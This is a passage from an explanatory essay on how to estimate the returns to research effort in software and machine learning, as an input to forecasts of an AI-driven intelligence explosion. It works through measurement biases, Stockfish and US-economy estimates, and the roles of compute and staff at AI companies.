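All these counts assume that a field's progress comes from its own researchers. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft introduced residual connections to help train very deep networks for image recognition. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer has to learn only a correction. The Transformer, introduced two years later for translation, has one around each of its main components. A count of language researchers therefore leaves out people who contributed to the efficiency of language models. Researchers later adapted the Transformer for images, so a count of vision researchers has the same problem.

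Spillovers like these distort r only if the neighbouring field grows at a different rate. Suppose the number of language researchers rises from 100 to 1,600 while the number of vision researchers rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Effort on language alone has doubled four times, but the two groups together have grown only 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. Using the combined count more than doubles the estimate of r. That estimate is surely too high, because it assumes a vision researcher contributes as much to progress in language as a language researcher does, but there is no obvious way to choose better weights.

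Economists face the same difficulty elsewhere. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but dropped it. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they explain that the research behind the decline ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and that they did not know how to build a series that captured it all.

AI companies have also drawn on university research. For example, two doctoral students devised the Adam optimiser in 2014, and developers later used it to train most large language models. A study that compares a company's efficiency gains with its own staff leaves out such contributions. Because the companies grew faster than university departments, the study overestimates the growth in research effort and underestimates r.

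Secrecy biases counts of authors and papers in the opposite direction. Leading companies once described their models in detail, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method. Suppose the true workforce has grown 16-fold, but half of today's researchers no longer publish. The author count has then grown only 8-fold, which is three doublings instead of four, so r comes out a third too high. The error is largest in the period when, on most estimates, efficiency grew fastest.

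Secrecy may also reduce productivity itself. Companies that hide their results from each other have to make the same discoveries separately and repeat each other's failed experiments. This duplication alone would lower growth per researcher across the industry.

### Are newer researchers less productive?

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the economists' data on research effort and disputes only their explanation. The essay compares the economy to a car that needs more and more fuel for the same acceleration. The car may need more fuel because it is already going fast, but it could also be climbing a hill or have a worn engine. Similarly, research may take more effort because the average ability of researchers has fallen.

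*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce employed in research tripled over roughly that period. If the most able people tend to become researchers first, such an expansion must bring in less productive people.

The estimate of researchers' ability is based on pay. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as the graduate share of the workforce rose from 10% to 37%, which in the model implies that the additional graduates were much less productive than earlier ones. The expansion of college education accounts for all of the estimated decline in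 researchers' average ability. The share of graduates who go into research fell, which raised the average slightly.

The 49% figure depends on a model that assumes ability follows a particular statistical distribution and pay reflects ability. Other data offer some support. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report in the supplement to a later version that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s attracted about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. They warn that this could partly reflect inexperience, because inventors may now need longer to learn their field. Scores on an American aptitude test also fell among scientists and engineers between two generations, but not among other workers.

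If ability did fall this much, Bloom and his co-authors overestimated how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing spending by wages does not solve the problem, because they used the average wage of graduates, and the mix of graduates had changed too. Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises predicted long-run growth 1.85-fold, which in their model means r is higher by the same factor. The r of about 0.3 for the US economy would become nearly 0.6, still well below 1. Ekerdt and Wu call this kind of decline in ability transitional because the research share of the workforce cannot rise forever.

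The numbers do not apply to machine learning, but the reasoning might, because the field has grown so quickly. Suppose the broad count of vision researchers rose tenfold and each newcomer contributed half as much as the original members. Effective effort would then have risen only 5.5-fold, and the r of 4.0 would become 5.4. Newcomers may instead be more able than the original members, since high pay and prestige have attracted strong physicists and mathematicians who would not have considered the field in 2010. In that case, a headcount understates the growth of effort.

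### How long does research take to pay off?

Bloom and his co-authors divide each period's growth by the number of researchers in the same period. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses its value. Their main evidence is American agriculture. They accept that research effort there has grown much faster than productivity, but dispute that this shows ideas are getting harder to find.

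When research effort grows at a steady rate, a lag between effort and results doesn't change r. If effort doubles every year and results take two years to appear, the calculation divides by four times as many researchers as it should, but the error is the same factor every year, so the growth rates and their ratio stay the same. A stock of past research that loses a fixed percentage of its value each year also eventually grows as fast as effort, so using it to measure effort then gives the same r.

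The lag between research and its results distorts measured productivity when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose a field's workforce grows by 10% a year until 2022 and then doubles every year, results take two years, and ideas get no harder to find. Progress in 2024 reflects the workforce of 2022, but the calculation divides it by the 2024 workforce, which is four times as large. Before the boom, the same lag made the divisor only 21% too large. Progress per researcher therefore appears to fall by 70% between 2022 and 2024, only because the newcomers' work has not yet produced results.

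Machine learning is vulnerable to this error because interest in it has come in waves. The lag between research and its results can be short, as with the two years from residual connections to the Transformer. But mixture-of-experts networks date from the early 1990s and became standard in large language models only in the 2020s, so no single lag fits both cases. Any estimate of r should therefore give less weight to recent growth in effort than to older growth, because some of its results are not yet in the data.

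### Do the findings depend on the series chosen?

Guzey and colleagues most directly criticized the economists' measures of effort in a 2021 critique. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey's group argues that the decline in research productivity disappears under reasonable changes to the input series, especially for Moore's law.

Bloom and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. Research productivity fell in every version of their chip series, including those in which effort rose 8-fold to 26-fold, and it fell even more steeply when they counted only Intel or only Intel and AMD. They also said they had left out cases where they could not match the research to the result. Ekerdt and Wu independently support the economy-wide count. Their own count, based on surveys of what people do at work, has grown since 1960 in a way consistent with Bloom and colleagues' measure.

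Nintil reworked the chip data and found that the measured growth in research effort depends heavily on which companies are counted. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Wages nearly doubled over the same period, so by the economists' method AMD's research effort grew by only about 25%. But AMD no longer makes its own chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers work on fitting more transistors into the same space, and their combined research spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. Dividing by wages gives an 8-fold increase in effort. Adjusting for general inflation instead gives about 10-fold (the post gives 8.3, but its own inflation figure of 55.5% implies the higher number).

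These figures partly support the objection. With chip density growing at a constant rate, growth per researcher fell by about 20% if one counts AMD alone, and by nearly 90% if one counts TSMC and its suppliers. The size of the decline depends on the series used, but at least for chips, there is a decline in every series because effort rose in all of them. AMD alone is also a poor choice, since it leaves out the companies that made the chips denser.

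The objection has more force for the economy as a whole. Erdil and his co-authors propose that, at a minimum, the data should show that a measure of effort affects progress. The American series does not meet this standard. If research effort had no influence on productivity, a link at least as strong as the one in the data would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. Another series would not necessarily do better, and they found that often none does.

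Another argument is that researchers may be pursuing goals that the measure of progress leaves out. Clancy reports that Guzey and Rischel see technological progress as mainly the creation of new kinds of technology, which measures of existing ones miss. Bloom and his co-authors have a partial answer in medicine, where each year of life saved came to require more research even though successive treatments used entirely new technologies. In machine learning, a count of researchers may include people who teach models to generate video or control robots but add nothing to the efficiency of language models. If their share of the field has grown, the count overstates the growth of effort on efficiency.

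Changing the measure of output can even reverse the result. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study of all American firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input increased, and labour productivity tended to grow faster at firms whose patents grew faster. This is evidence against the view that ideas in general have become harder to find, but only if a patent represents as much of an idea as it used to. Changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file for the same research, and the later inventors in Ekerdt and Wu's data received fewer citations.

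## What returns to research effort do the statistical estimates find?

The simplest way to estimate r, the returns to research effort, is to divide growth rates. Erdil and colleagues compare this naive method with three others that can use more of a field's history. In the case where they have the best data, the naive estimate is nearly three times as high as the careful one. For machine learning, their central estimates of r are above 1 but too uncertain to rule out low returns. Growth per researcher fell fast under all of these estimates.

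### Four methods

The naive method needs only two average growth rates. Even outside steady growth, it works well if effort never falls and λ, the exponent on effort, is large. When λ is small it can go badly wrong. The reason becomes clear if one solves the Jones equation for a whole period instead of a single moment:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral adds up I^λ from t₁ to t₂, so progress depends on the total research effort over that period, counted this way. A team that never grows still adds to the total every day, so A keeps rising. But the naive method attributes all the progress to the team's growth.

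Bloom and his co-authors used a method similar to the naive one. They divided the fall in growth per researcher between two periods by the rise in A, measuring both changes in logarithms. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this is accurate to within a few percent for the American economy. They still advise against it, because the error can be much larger with other data and better methods need no more information.

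To estimate λ and β separately, one needs A's growth and the level of effort over at least three periods, since the equation has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β). Even a simple allowance for random noise raises that to four. With many more periods than this, a researcher can take the logarithm of the Jones equation and fit a linear regression:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Each period supplies one point, and the regression finds the β and λ that fit the points best. The periods must be short, so that effort hardly changes within each one. The growth rate of A must also be positive in every period, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the regression does not work for the whole US economy.

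Maximum likelihood estimation can handle such setbacks. The researcher adds randomness to the Jones equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. With plenty of data, this is the best of the four methods, provided the researcher chooses the right kind of randomness. Erdil and colleagues describe several ways of adding it and warn that the choice can change the estimates substantially.

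When data are scarce, the estimates come from Bayesian updating. This begins with a prior, a spread of values for λ and β that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. Each combination of values then gains or loses weight according to how well it would have predicted the data. The method can be used with a single measurement, but the result then depends heavily on the prior.

### The best-measured case

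Stockfish is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers propose changes to the code, and volunteers' computers test them through a platform called Fishtest. Since 2013, the project has recorded the program's gains in strength and the number of tests completed each day, which gives researchers an unusually detailed history of output and effort.

In the project's own data, doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points. Erdil and colleagues used this to convert strength into efficiency, so a version that plays 99 points better than an older one with the same computing time counts as twice as efficient. They fitted the equation by maximum likelihood to 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests.

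| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

A λ of 0.392 means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. A β of 0.476 means that each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth from a given number of tests by 28%. The project therefore has to run 2.3 times as many tests each time efficiency doubles to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. So ideas for improving Stockfish have become harder to find, and returns are probably low. The evidence for low returns is much weaker, because the estimate of 0.825 is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

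The data also provide evidence that the number of tests affects progress, which many measures of effort fail to do. If the number of tests had no influence (a λ of 0), a link as strong as the observed one would turn up by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The researchers also fitted one model with λ free and one with λ fixed at 0 to the first 80% of the data, and compared how well each predicted the rest. The model with λ free gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high, which they regard as only a slight advantage.

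In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and its efficiency jumped. Such a jump would be nearly impossible under normally distributed noise, so a model with that noise could fit it only by distorting λ and β. The researchers therefore modeled the noise with a family of distributions that allows for occasional very large gains. They also made sure that the jump fell within the first 80% of the data, since neither model could otherwise have been fitted to allow for such jumps.

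### Why the naive answer is three times as high

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive estimate of 2.4 for r, which implies that research into chess programs has high returns. The full model's estimate is 0.825, which implies that the returns are probably low.

The two differ because Stockfish was not in steady growth. With an r of 0.825, a 23% yearly increase in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The actual rate was almost three times that, so something other than the increase in testing must explain most of the progress. In the Jones equation, the explanation is that a project improves quickly, even at constant effort, while its efficiency is still low relative to that effort.

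A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. It covers ten years, compounds the average growth rates above continuously, uses the fitted values of λ and β, and leaves out randomness. Efficiency then rises about 245-fold. For the equation to produce that total, efficiency must grow at a rate of about 164% a year at the start, slowing to 30% by the end and continuing toward 19%. If the number of tests had never risen, the same equation would still have produced a 97-fold gain, or 6.6 of the 7.9 doublings. The naive method attributes all 7.9 to the growth of testing.

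The real history was less smooth than this, and the leap of 2020 also contributed to the average growth rate. But the calculation suggests that a naive estimate of r is likely to be too high when progress was faster at the beginning of the period than at the end.

### How far can Stockfish be generalised?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives Stockfish more weight than any other field because its data are the best. That is reasonable on grounds of data quality, but the standard error of 0.15 reflects only part of the uncertainty in the result.

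The estimate of r depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computing time is worth. If it were worth 82 points instead of 99, every gain in strength would represent more efficiency, β would be lower, and r would be exactly 1. The measure of effort is also a count of experiments, mostly run on donated machines, which is a poor guide to how many people were developing the program. It leaves out the research behind the neural network of 2020, which Fishtest did not record. That network brought a large gain, and its design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

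Stockfish's efficiency is the efficiency of running a finished program, while most studies of machine learning measure the compute needed for training. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for these two kinds of efficiency.

### Sixty-seven years with the information of three

The American economy has a much longer record, but it provides less information about the returns to research. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives a naive r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model with ordinary noise to yearly figures assembled by Bloom and colleagues. Their best estimate of r was 0.245, close to the naive one, but their estimates of β (5.4, with a standard error of 2.5) and λ (1.3, with a standard error of 0.8) were imprecise.

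The separate estimates are so imprecise because productivity and effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, a problem known as collinearity. If λ is 1 and β is 3.65, for example, the growth of effort adds 5.15% to the growth rate of productivity each year, and the rise of productivity takes away 5.15% (3.65 × 1.41), so the growth rate stays constant. If both exponents were half as large, the two effects would also be half as large and would still cancel. Both cases produce the same steady growth, so only the years in which one series departs from its trend help to estimate λ and β separately.

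For estimating the two exponents separately, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ². With ρ at 0.974, that factor is 0.051, so the 67 yearly figures provide about as much information as three independent ones. The Stockfish data don't have this problem because the number of tests and the program's efficiency were much less closely correlated.

Collinearity affects the ratio r less, as long as effort has some effect. When the researchers refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress down. Without those six, the median r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. But the data are also compatible with a λ of zero, in which case r is also zero and dividing the growth rates is meaningless.

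These figures give little reason to believe that research drives American productivity. If it does, they imply that r is about a quarter and that ideas have become much harder to find. Revisions of β matter little compared with this doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a revision that lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4, assuming λ is 1. This raises r from 0.32 to 0.42, which is still far below 1.

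### Machine learning, from one number per field

Returns to research effort are hard to estimate in machine learning, as in the American economy, because efficiency and the number of researchers have both risen steeply. A worse problem is that for most fields the only measure of output is a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian updating, with the author counts described in the previous section, to estimate returns for two fields of machine learning and two older kinds of software.

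| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Naive r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The measure of efficiency in the table varies by field. For vision, it is the training compute needed to reach a given accuracy. For reinforcement learning, it is the amount of practice a program needs to learn a task, regardless of how much compute it uses. For the other two fields, it is the time the software takes to solve a problem.

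All four medians are above 1. Given the model and the prior, the probability that r exceeds 1 is between 75% and 95% for vision and for reinforcement learning, and a little over 50% for linear programming. The whole 90% interval lies above 1 only for SAT solvers, where the output figure is especially rough. The researchers derived that figure by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

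The number of vision authors doubled about every 13 months (9 × 1.45), so if efficiency grew steadily, its growth per author halved just as often, even though r is above 1. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding halving time is 18 months.

These estimates cannot prove that ideas got harder to find (β above zero), because the prior allowed only positive values of β. The median β for vision is 0.99, with an interval from 0.22 to 4.05, but the interval would have excluded zero whatever the data. Better evidence is that efficiency grew no faster on average than 2.5-fold a year despite an almost 600-fold increase in authors. If β were zero and the number of authors mattered at all, progress should have sped up continuously.

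### Language models

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, applied the same Bayesian method to language models. They measured effort by counting papers that the OpenAlex database labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. They counted papers instead of authors so that researchers who publish more count for more. For output, they used existing estimates that language models' training efficiency improves about threefold a year.

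Their central estimate of r was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. Under the naive method, r could be below 1 only if the number of papers had doubled faster than about every eight months. On its face, this is the strongest statistical evidence for high returns in machine learning.

Ho and Whitfill place limited trust in their estimate, partly because the count of papers misses spillovers from other fields and engineers who never publish. They also point out that the exponents behind such estimates are unrealistic. In all four of the earlier fields, the median λ is above 1, from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite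 a survey of earlier economic studies that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is reliable even though the separate values are not. It would be if growth were steady, but nobody can check that with only one growth rate per field.

### How much comes from the prior?

The prior for λ and β was deliberately vague, with a median of 1 for each and 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. Their ratio r therefore had a prior median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate for vision narrowed that range to 0.82–2.42, which seems like a lot to learn from one number.

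The prior on the model's starting speed is also part of the explanation. Erdil and colleagues set its scale so that efficiency would typically begin by growing r times as fast as effort, because they see steady exponential growth in both in many fields. The naive formula assumes this same relationship, so the prior already favours values of r near the naive estimate. The close agreement between the two methods for vision (1.44 and 1.45) is therefore weak confirmation of either.

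The researchers acknowledge that this choice has a considerable effect. When progress is much slower than the assumed starting speed, the calculation tends to lower the estimated returns to account for some of the slowness. Each median lies between its naive estimate and 1, the centre of the prior. The shift is small for vision but large for linear programming, where r drops from 1.51 to 1.08.

The naive r of 1.45 for vision could be too high if progress slowed, as it did for Stockfish. Suppose that vision had the same λ as Stockfish, 0.392, and that its efficiency also grew three times as fast at the beginning as on average. With the overall growth in efficiency and authors in the table, the Jones equation would then give an r of 0.9, turning high returns into low ones. The correction is smaller than for Stockfish because the number of vision authors grew far faster than the number of chess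 tests, so the early years matter less. If progress instead accelerated over the decade, r would be higher than 1.45.

Yearly efficiency figures would show whether progress in vision had slowed, and would let researchers test whether the Jones equation fits at all. With one data point, any equation that has an adjustable constant will fit. The Jones equation may not fit machine learning, because economists have mostly checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes, whereas efficiency in machine learning has grown by more than 100% a year.

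### A different growth rate for the same field

Even the single output figure for vision is in dispute. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while the Bayesian estimate uses nine months. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, using 16 months instead of nine lowers r from 1.45 to about 0.8. The 16-month figure covers only the years to 2019, when the number of authors probably grew faster than over the full decade, which would reduce r further.

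Davidson thinks the slower figure, from Hernandez and Brown, is better for estimating what researchers could achieve without ever more hardware. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed, so their result leaves out inventions that help only in larger training runs. On this view, vision research has had low returns at a fixed level of performance and high returns when methods could take advantage of growing compute.

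Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adjusts the estimates upwards. It starts from the Bayesian results and adds a calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a stand-in for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. The ratio of these rates gives an r of about 4, though Forethought calls the assumptions behind this questionable. It also argues that studies of training efficiency miss techniques applied after training and entirely new capabilities. Counting the first might double r, and counting the second might double it again. Forethought's best guess is an r of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware were fixed.

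These upward adjustments are judgements, and they would also require counting the people who did the extra work. Where such work has grown from almost nothing, counting them could make research effort grow much faster in the estimates, which would cancel part of the increase in r.

### Did researchers cause the progress?

All these estimates treat research effort as the cause and progress as the effect, but researchers are also drawn to fields that look promising, a problem economists call endogeneity. After AlexNet's success in 2012, for example, researchers moved into deep learning because it was already producing results.

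The ratio r can be misleading because progress can itself attract researchers. As an extreme case, suppose that vision efficiency would have doubled every nine months however many people worked on it, thanks to a few leading groups and better hardware, and that this success attracted enough newcomers to double the number of authors every 13 months. The data would be identical to the real data, and every method would produce the same r of about 1.45. But r would measure how strongly success attracts researchers, since doubling the number of authors would have had no effect on progress.

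The Stockfish estimate could also be biased. Developers may run more tests when they have many good ideas, which would make testing look more useful than it is, or when progress has stalled, which would make it look less useful. Erdil and colleagues concede that correcting for this could overturn their finding that testing matters.

The usual remedy is to find an "instrument", something that affects progress only by changing research effort. For Stockfish, this might be a rise in electricity prices that led volunteers to switch off their machines, since the higher prices would not make chess ideas any worse. The researchers looked for a suitable instrument with enough data and found none. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group achieves. Random assignment would remove the problem, because promising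 projects could no longer attract more resources.

### If language models improve tenfold a year

The estimate of r for language models assumes that efficiency grows about threefold a year, but most later studies find faster growth. In the guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold and says that correcting the assumption should raise estimates of r several-fold. However, for the same growth in research effort, going from threefold to tenfold only about doubles the naive estimate (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1).

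The next table applies this to effort that doubles or triples each year. These rates are the ends of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite from estimates of growth in total staff at leading AI companies from 2023 to 2025. Effort here excludes experiment compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
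| 6× | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 50× | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The first and last rows are the ends of Ho's 80% interval. Between them, r varies almost sixfold for the same growth in effort, so the returns could be either low or very high because of uncertainty about efficiency alone. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the returns would be high in both columns.

However, the tenfold rate cannot simply replace the threefold rate in the older estimate. Ho's guess is for recent years and includes post-training, so it should be compared with the growth of effort in those same years, including the people who work on post-training. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before post-training became important, and thinks progress may have sped up. If it did, growth was not steady, and the naive formula no longer gives r exactly.

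Switching from threefold to tenfold gains would do much less for growth per researcher. It would give the logarithmic growth rate a one-time 2.1-fold increase. With staff doubling every year, growth per researcher would return to its old level after about 13 months.

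## How much of the progress is due to growing compute for experiments?

Staff counts leave out the computing power researchers use for experiments. AI companies have increased this compute faster than they have hired, so comparing progress with headcount alone overstates how much of the gain came from adding researchers. Suppose a company doubles its staff and gives each researcher twice as many chips, so that it can run four times as many experiments. If efficiency doubles meanwhile, measuring research input by headcount gives an r of 1, but measuring it by the number of experiments gives 0.5.

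AI companies spend heavily on compute for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and other development work. Final runs made up 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

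### Combining compute and labour

To allow for both inputs, researchers replace the single measure of effort in the Jones equation, I, with a function F(K, L), where K is experiment compute and L is labour. The simplest choice is the Cobb–Douglas form, which Douglas and Verstyuk used for their benchmark index:

I = F(K, L) = K^ε L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1%. If ε is two-thirds, doubling compute raises effort by 59%, doubling the staff raises it by 26%, and doubling both doubles it. The growth rate of effort is then a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs:

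g_I = ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L

Nobody can observe ε directly, but a company's budget provides indirect evidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company keeps its costs as low as possible, ε equals compute's share of its research budget. Suppose such a company spends $2 on compute for every $1 on staff. Increasing compute by 1% then costs twice as much as increasing staff by 1%, so it must also add twice as much research effort. Otherwise, the company could get more research for the same money by moving some of it from one input to the other. In this example, ε is two-thirds. If the company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the share only reflects what its managers believe.

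AI companies may be far from this balance. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would increase its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would increase it only 1.18-fold. That would put ε near 0.3, even though Anthropic spends more on compute than on researchers. A company growing this fast may be unable to hire as many good people as it would like.

### The estimate from OpenAI's budget

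Ho and Whitfill, who estimated from paper counts that r for language models is above 1, also applied this method to OpenAI. They looked at the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.3) and its staff grew 2.3-fold (0.85). For efficiency, they used the standard estimate of threefold growth a year (1.1).

They set ε at 0.67. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes compute's share 59%. When they counted only research staff, added pay in shares and used a broader definition of research, the share rose to about 75%, and 0.67 is the average of the two. The result is

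g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

On headcount alone, r would be a fairly high 1.29 (1.1 ÷ 0.85), but counting compute brings it just below 1. Counting compute also makes the decline look steeper in the other two senses. Growth per unit of combined effort halves every seven months, compared with about every ten for growth per researcher. With λ at 1, β rises from 0.77 to 1.05, which means the difficulty of finding ideas increases faster.

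If a company adds researchers but no compute, effort grows only at (1 − ε) g_L, so each doubling of the staff comes with (1 − ε) × r, or 0.32, doublings of efficiency, which is a third of r. This figure matters most for predicting what would happen if the supply of researchers suddenly grew much faster than the supply of chips.

The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the progress was due to growing compute. Efficiency rises 27-fold over three years. With λ at 1, the Jones equation implies that it would have risen about 16-fold if only compute had grown, 6-fold if only the staff had grown, and 4-fold if neither had. Measured in doublings, slightly less than half of the progress depended on the growth of compute. Over a longer period, the share would rise towards three-quarters, because each further gain requires more effort and a fixed stock of chips would increasingly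 hold the company back.

### How sturdy is 0.96?

The next table varies the inputs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested quite different values: compute growing 4-fold a year, labour 1.6-fold and efficiency 3.5-fold, with an ε of only 0.4.

| Yearly growth of compute and labour | ε | Efficiency gain per year | r | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of labour, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
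| 3.7× and 2.3× (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.59 | 3× | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| | 0.67 | 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| | 0.75 | 3× | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| | 0.67 | 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 4× and 1.6× (Greenblatt) | 0.4 | 3.5× | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| | 0.67 | 3.5× | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| | 0.4 | 10× | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Changing compute's share barely affects r on Ho and Whitfill's figures, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. If the rates were identical, the share would have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute, staff and efficiency all tripled every year, so they get an r of 1 however companies divide their budgets. The share matters far more in the last column, where it determines how much of the effort stops growing.

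The budgets of other companies suggest that 0.67 is reasonable or slightly low. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, compute made up 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax in 2025, and 72% at Z.ai. At Anthropic it was at least 59%, since the staff figure there includes other costs. All three staff figures also include people who do no research, so the percentages understate compute's share. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu's larger estimate of compute spending is $4.5 billion, excluding final training runs. Compared with $700 million in salaries, that would put compute's share at 87%. But salaries exclude stock compensation. If they were only 40% of total pay, compute's share would be 72%.

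The growth rate of compute is less certain, because Ho and Whitfill derived it from spending. Computation gets cheaper over time, so compute grew faster than the money spent on it. If a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, g_K would be 1.56 and r would fall to 0.83. One could avoid measuring each input separately by dividing total research spending by an index of input prices, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index fits a field where compute gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not. Spending has kept growing at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, although this includes the compute that serves its customers.

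Two other corrections would raise the estimate. OpenAI builds on university research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. The dates also don't match, because the threefold efficiency gain comes from data that end in 2023, while the spending and staff figures mostly describe later years. If efficiency grew tenfold a year in those later years, r would be about 2, and the returns would be high even after counting compute.

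### Can people and compute replace each other?

The Cobb–Douglas form assumes that a company can always make up for a lack of one input with more of the other, though it needs more and more of the second input to do so. A more general formula lets the ease of substitution vary, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a company multiplies its labour by 100 but adds no compute. If σ is 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), effort rises tenfold. If σ is 2, it rises 30-fold, because people can readily do without extra compute. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and adding more researchers would not raise it beyond that. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

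Researchers could plausibly make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at a smaller scale. But scarce compute could also plausibly limit progress, because ideas have to be tested and some can only be tested with a lot of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

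ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. (They write the price as r, which has another meaning here.) When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. Compute did become far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies responded by using so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

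Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the input that matters is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. They measured this number by dividing research compute by the compute a company uses to train its models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

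The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Suppose the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment at 1% of the largest scale then costs a hundred times as much as before. If the price of compute is falling, its growing share of company budgets suggests substitutes, because companies are buying more of something that has become cheaper. If the price is rising, the same spending suggests complements, because companies apparently cannot do without it.

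### A ratio that never changes

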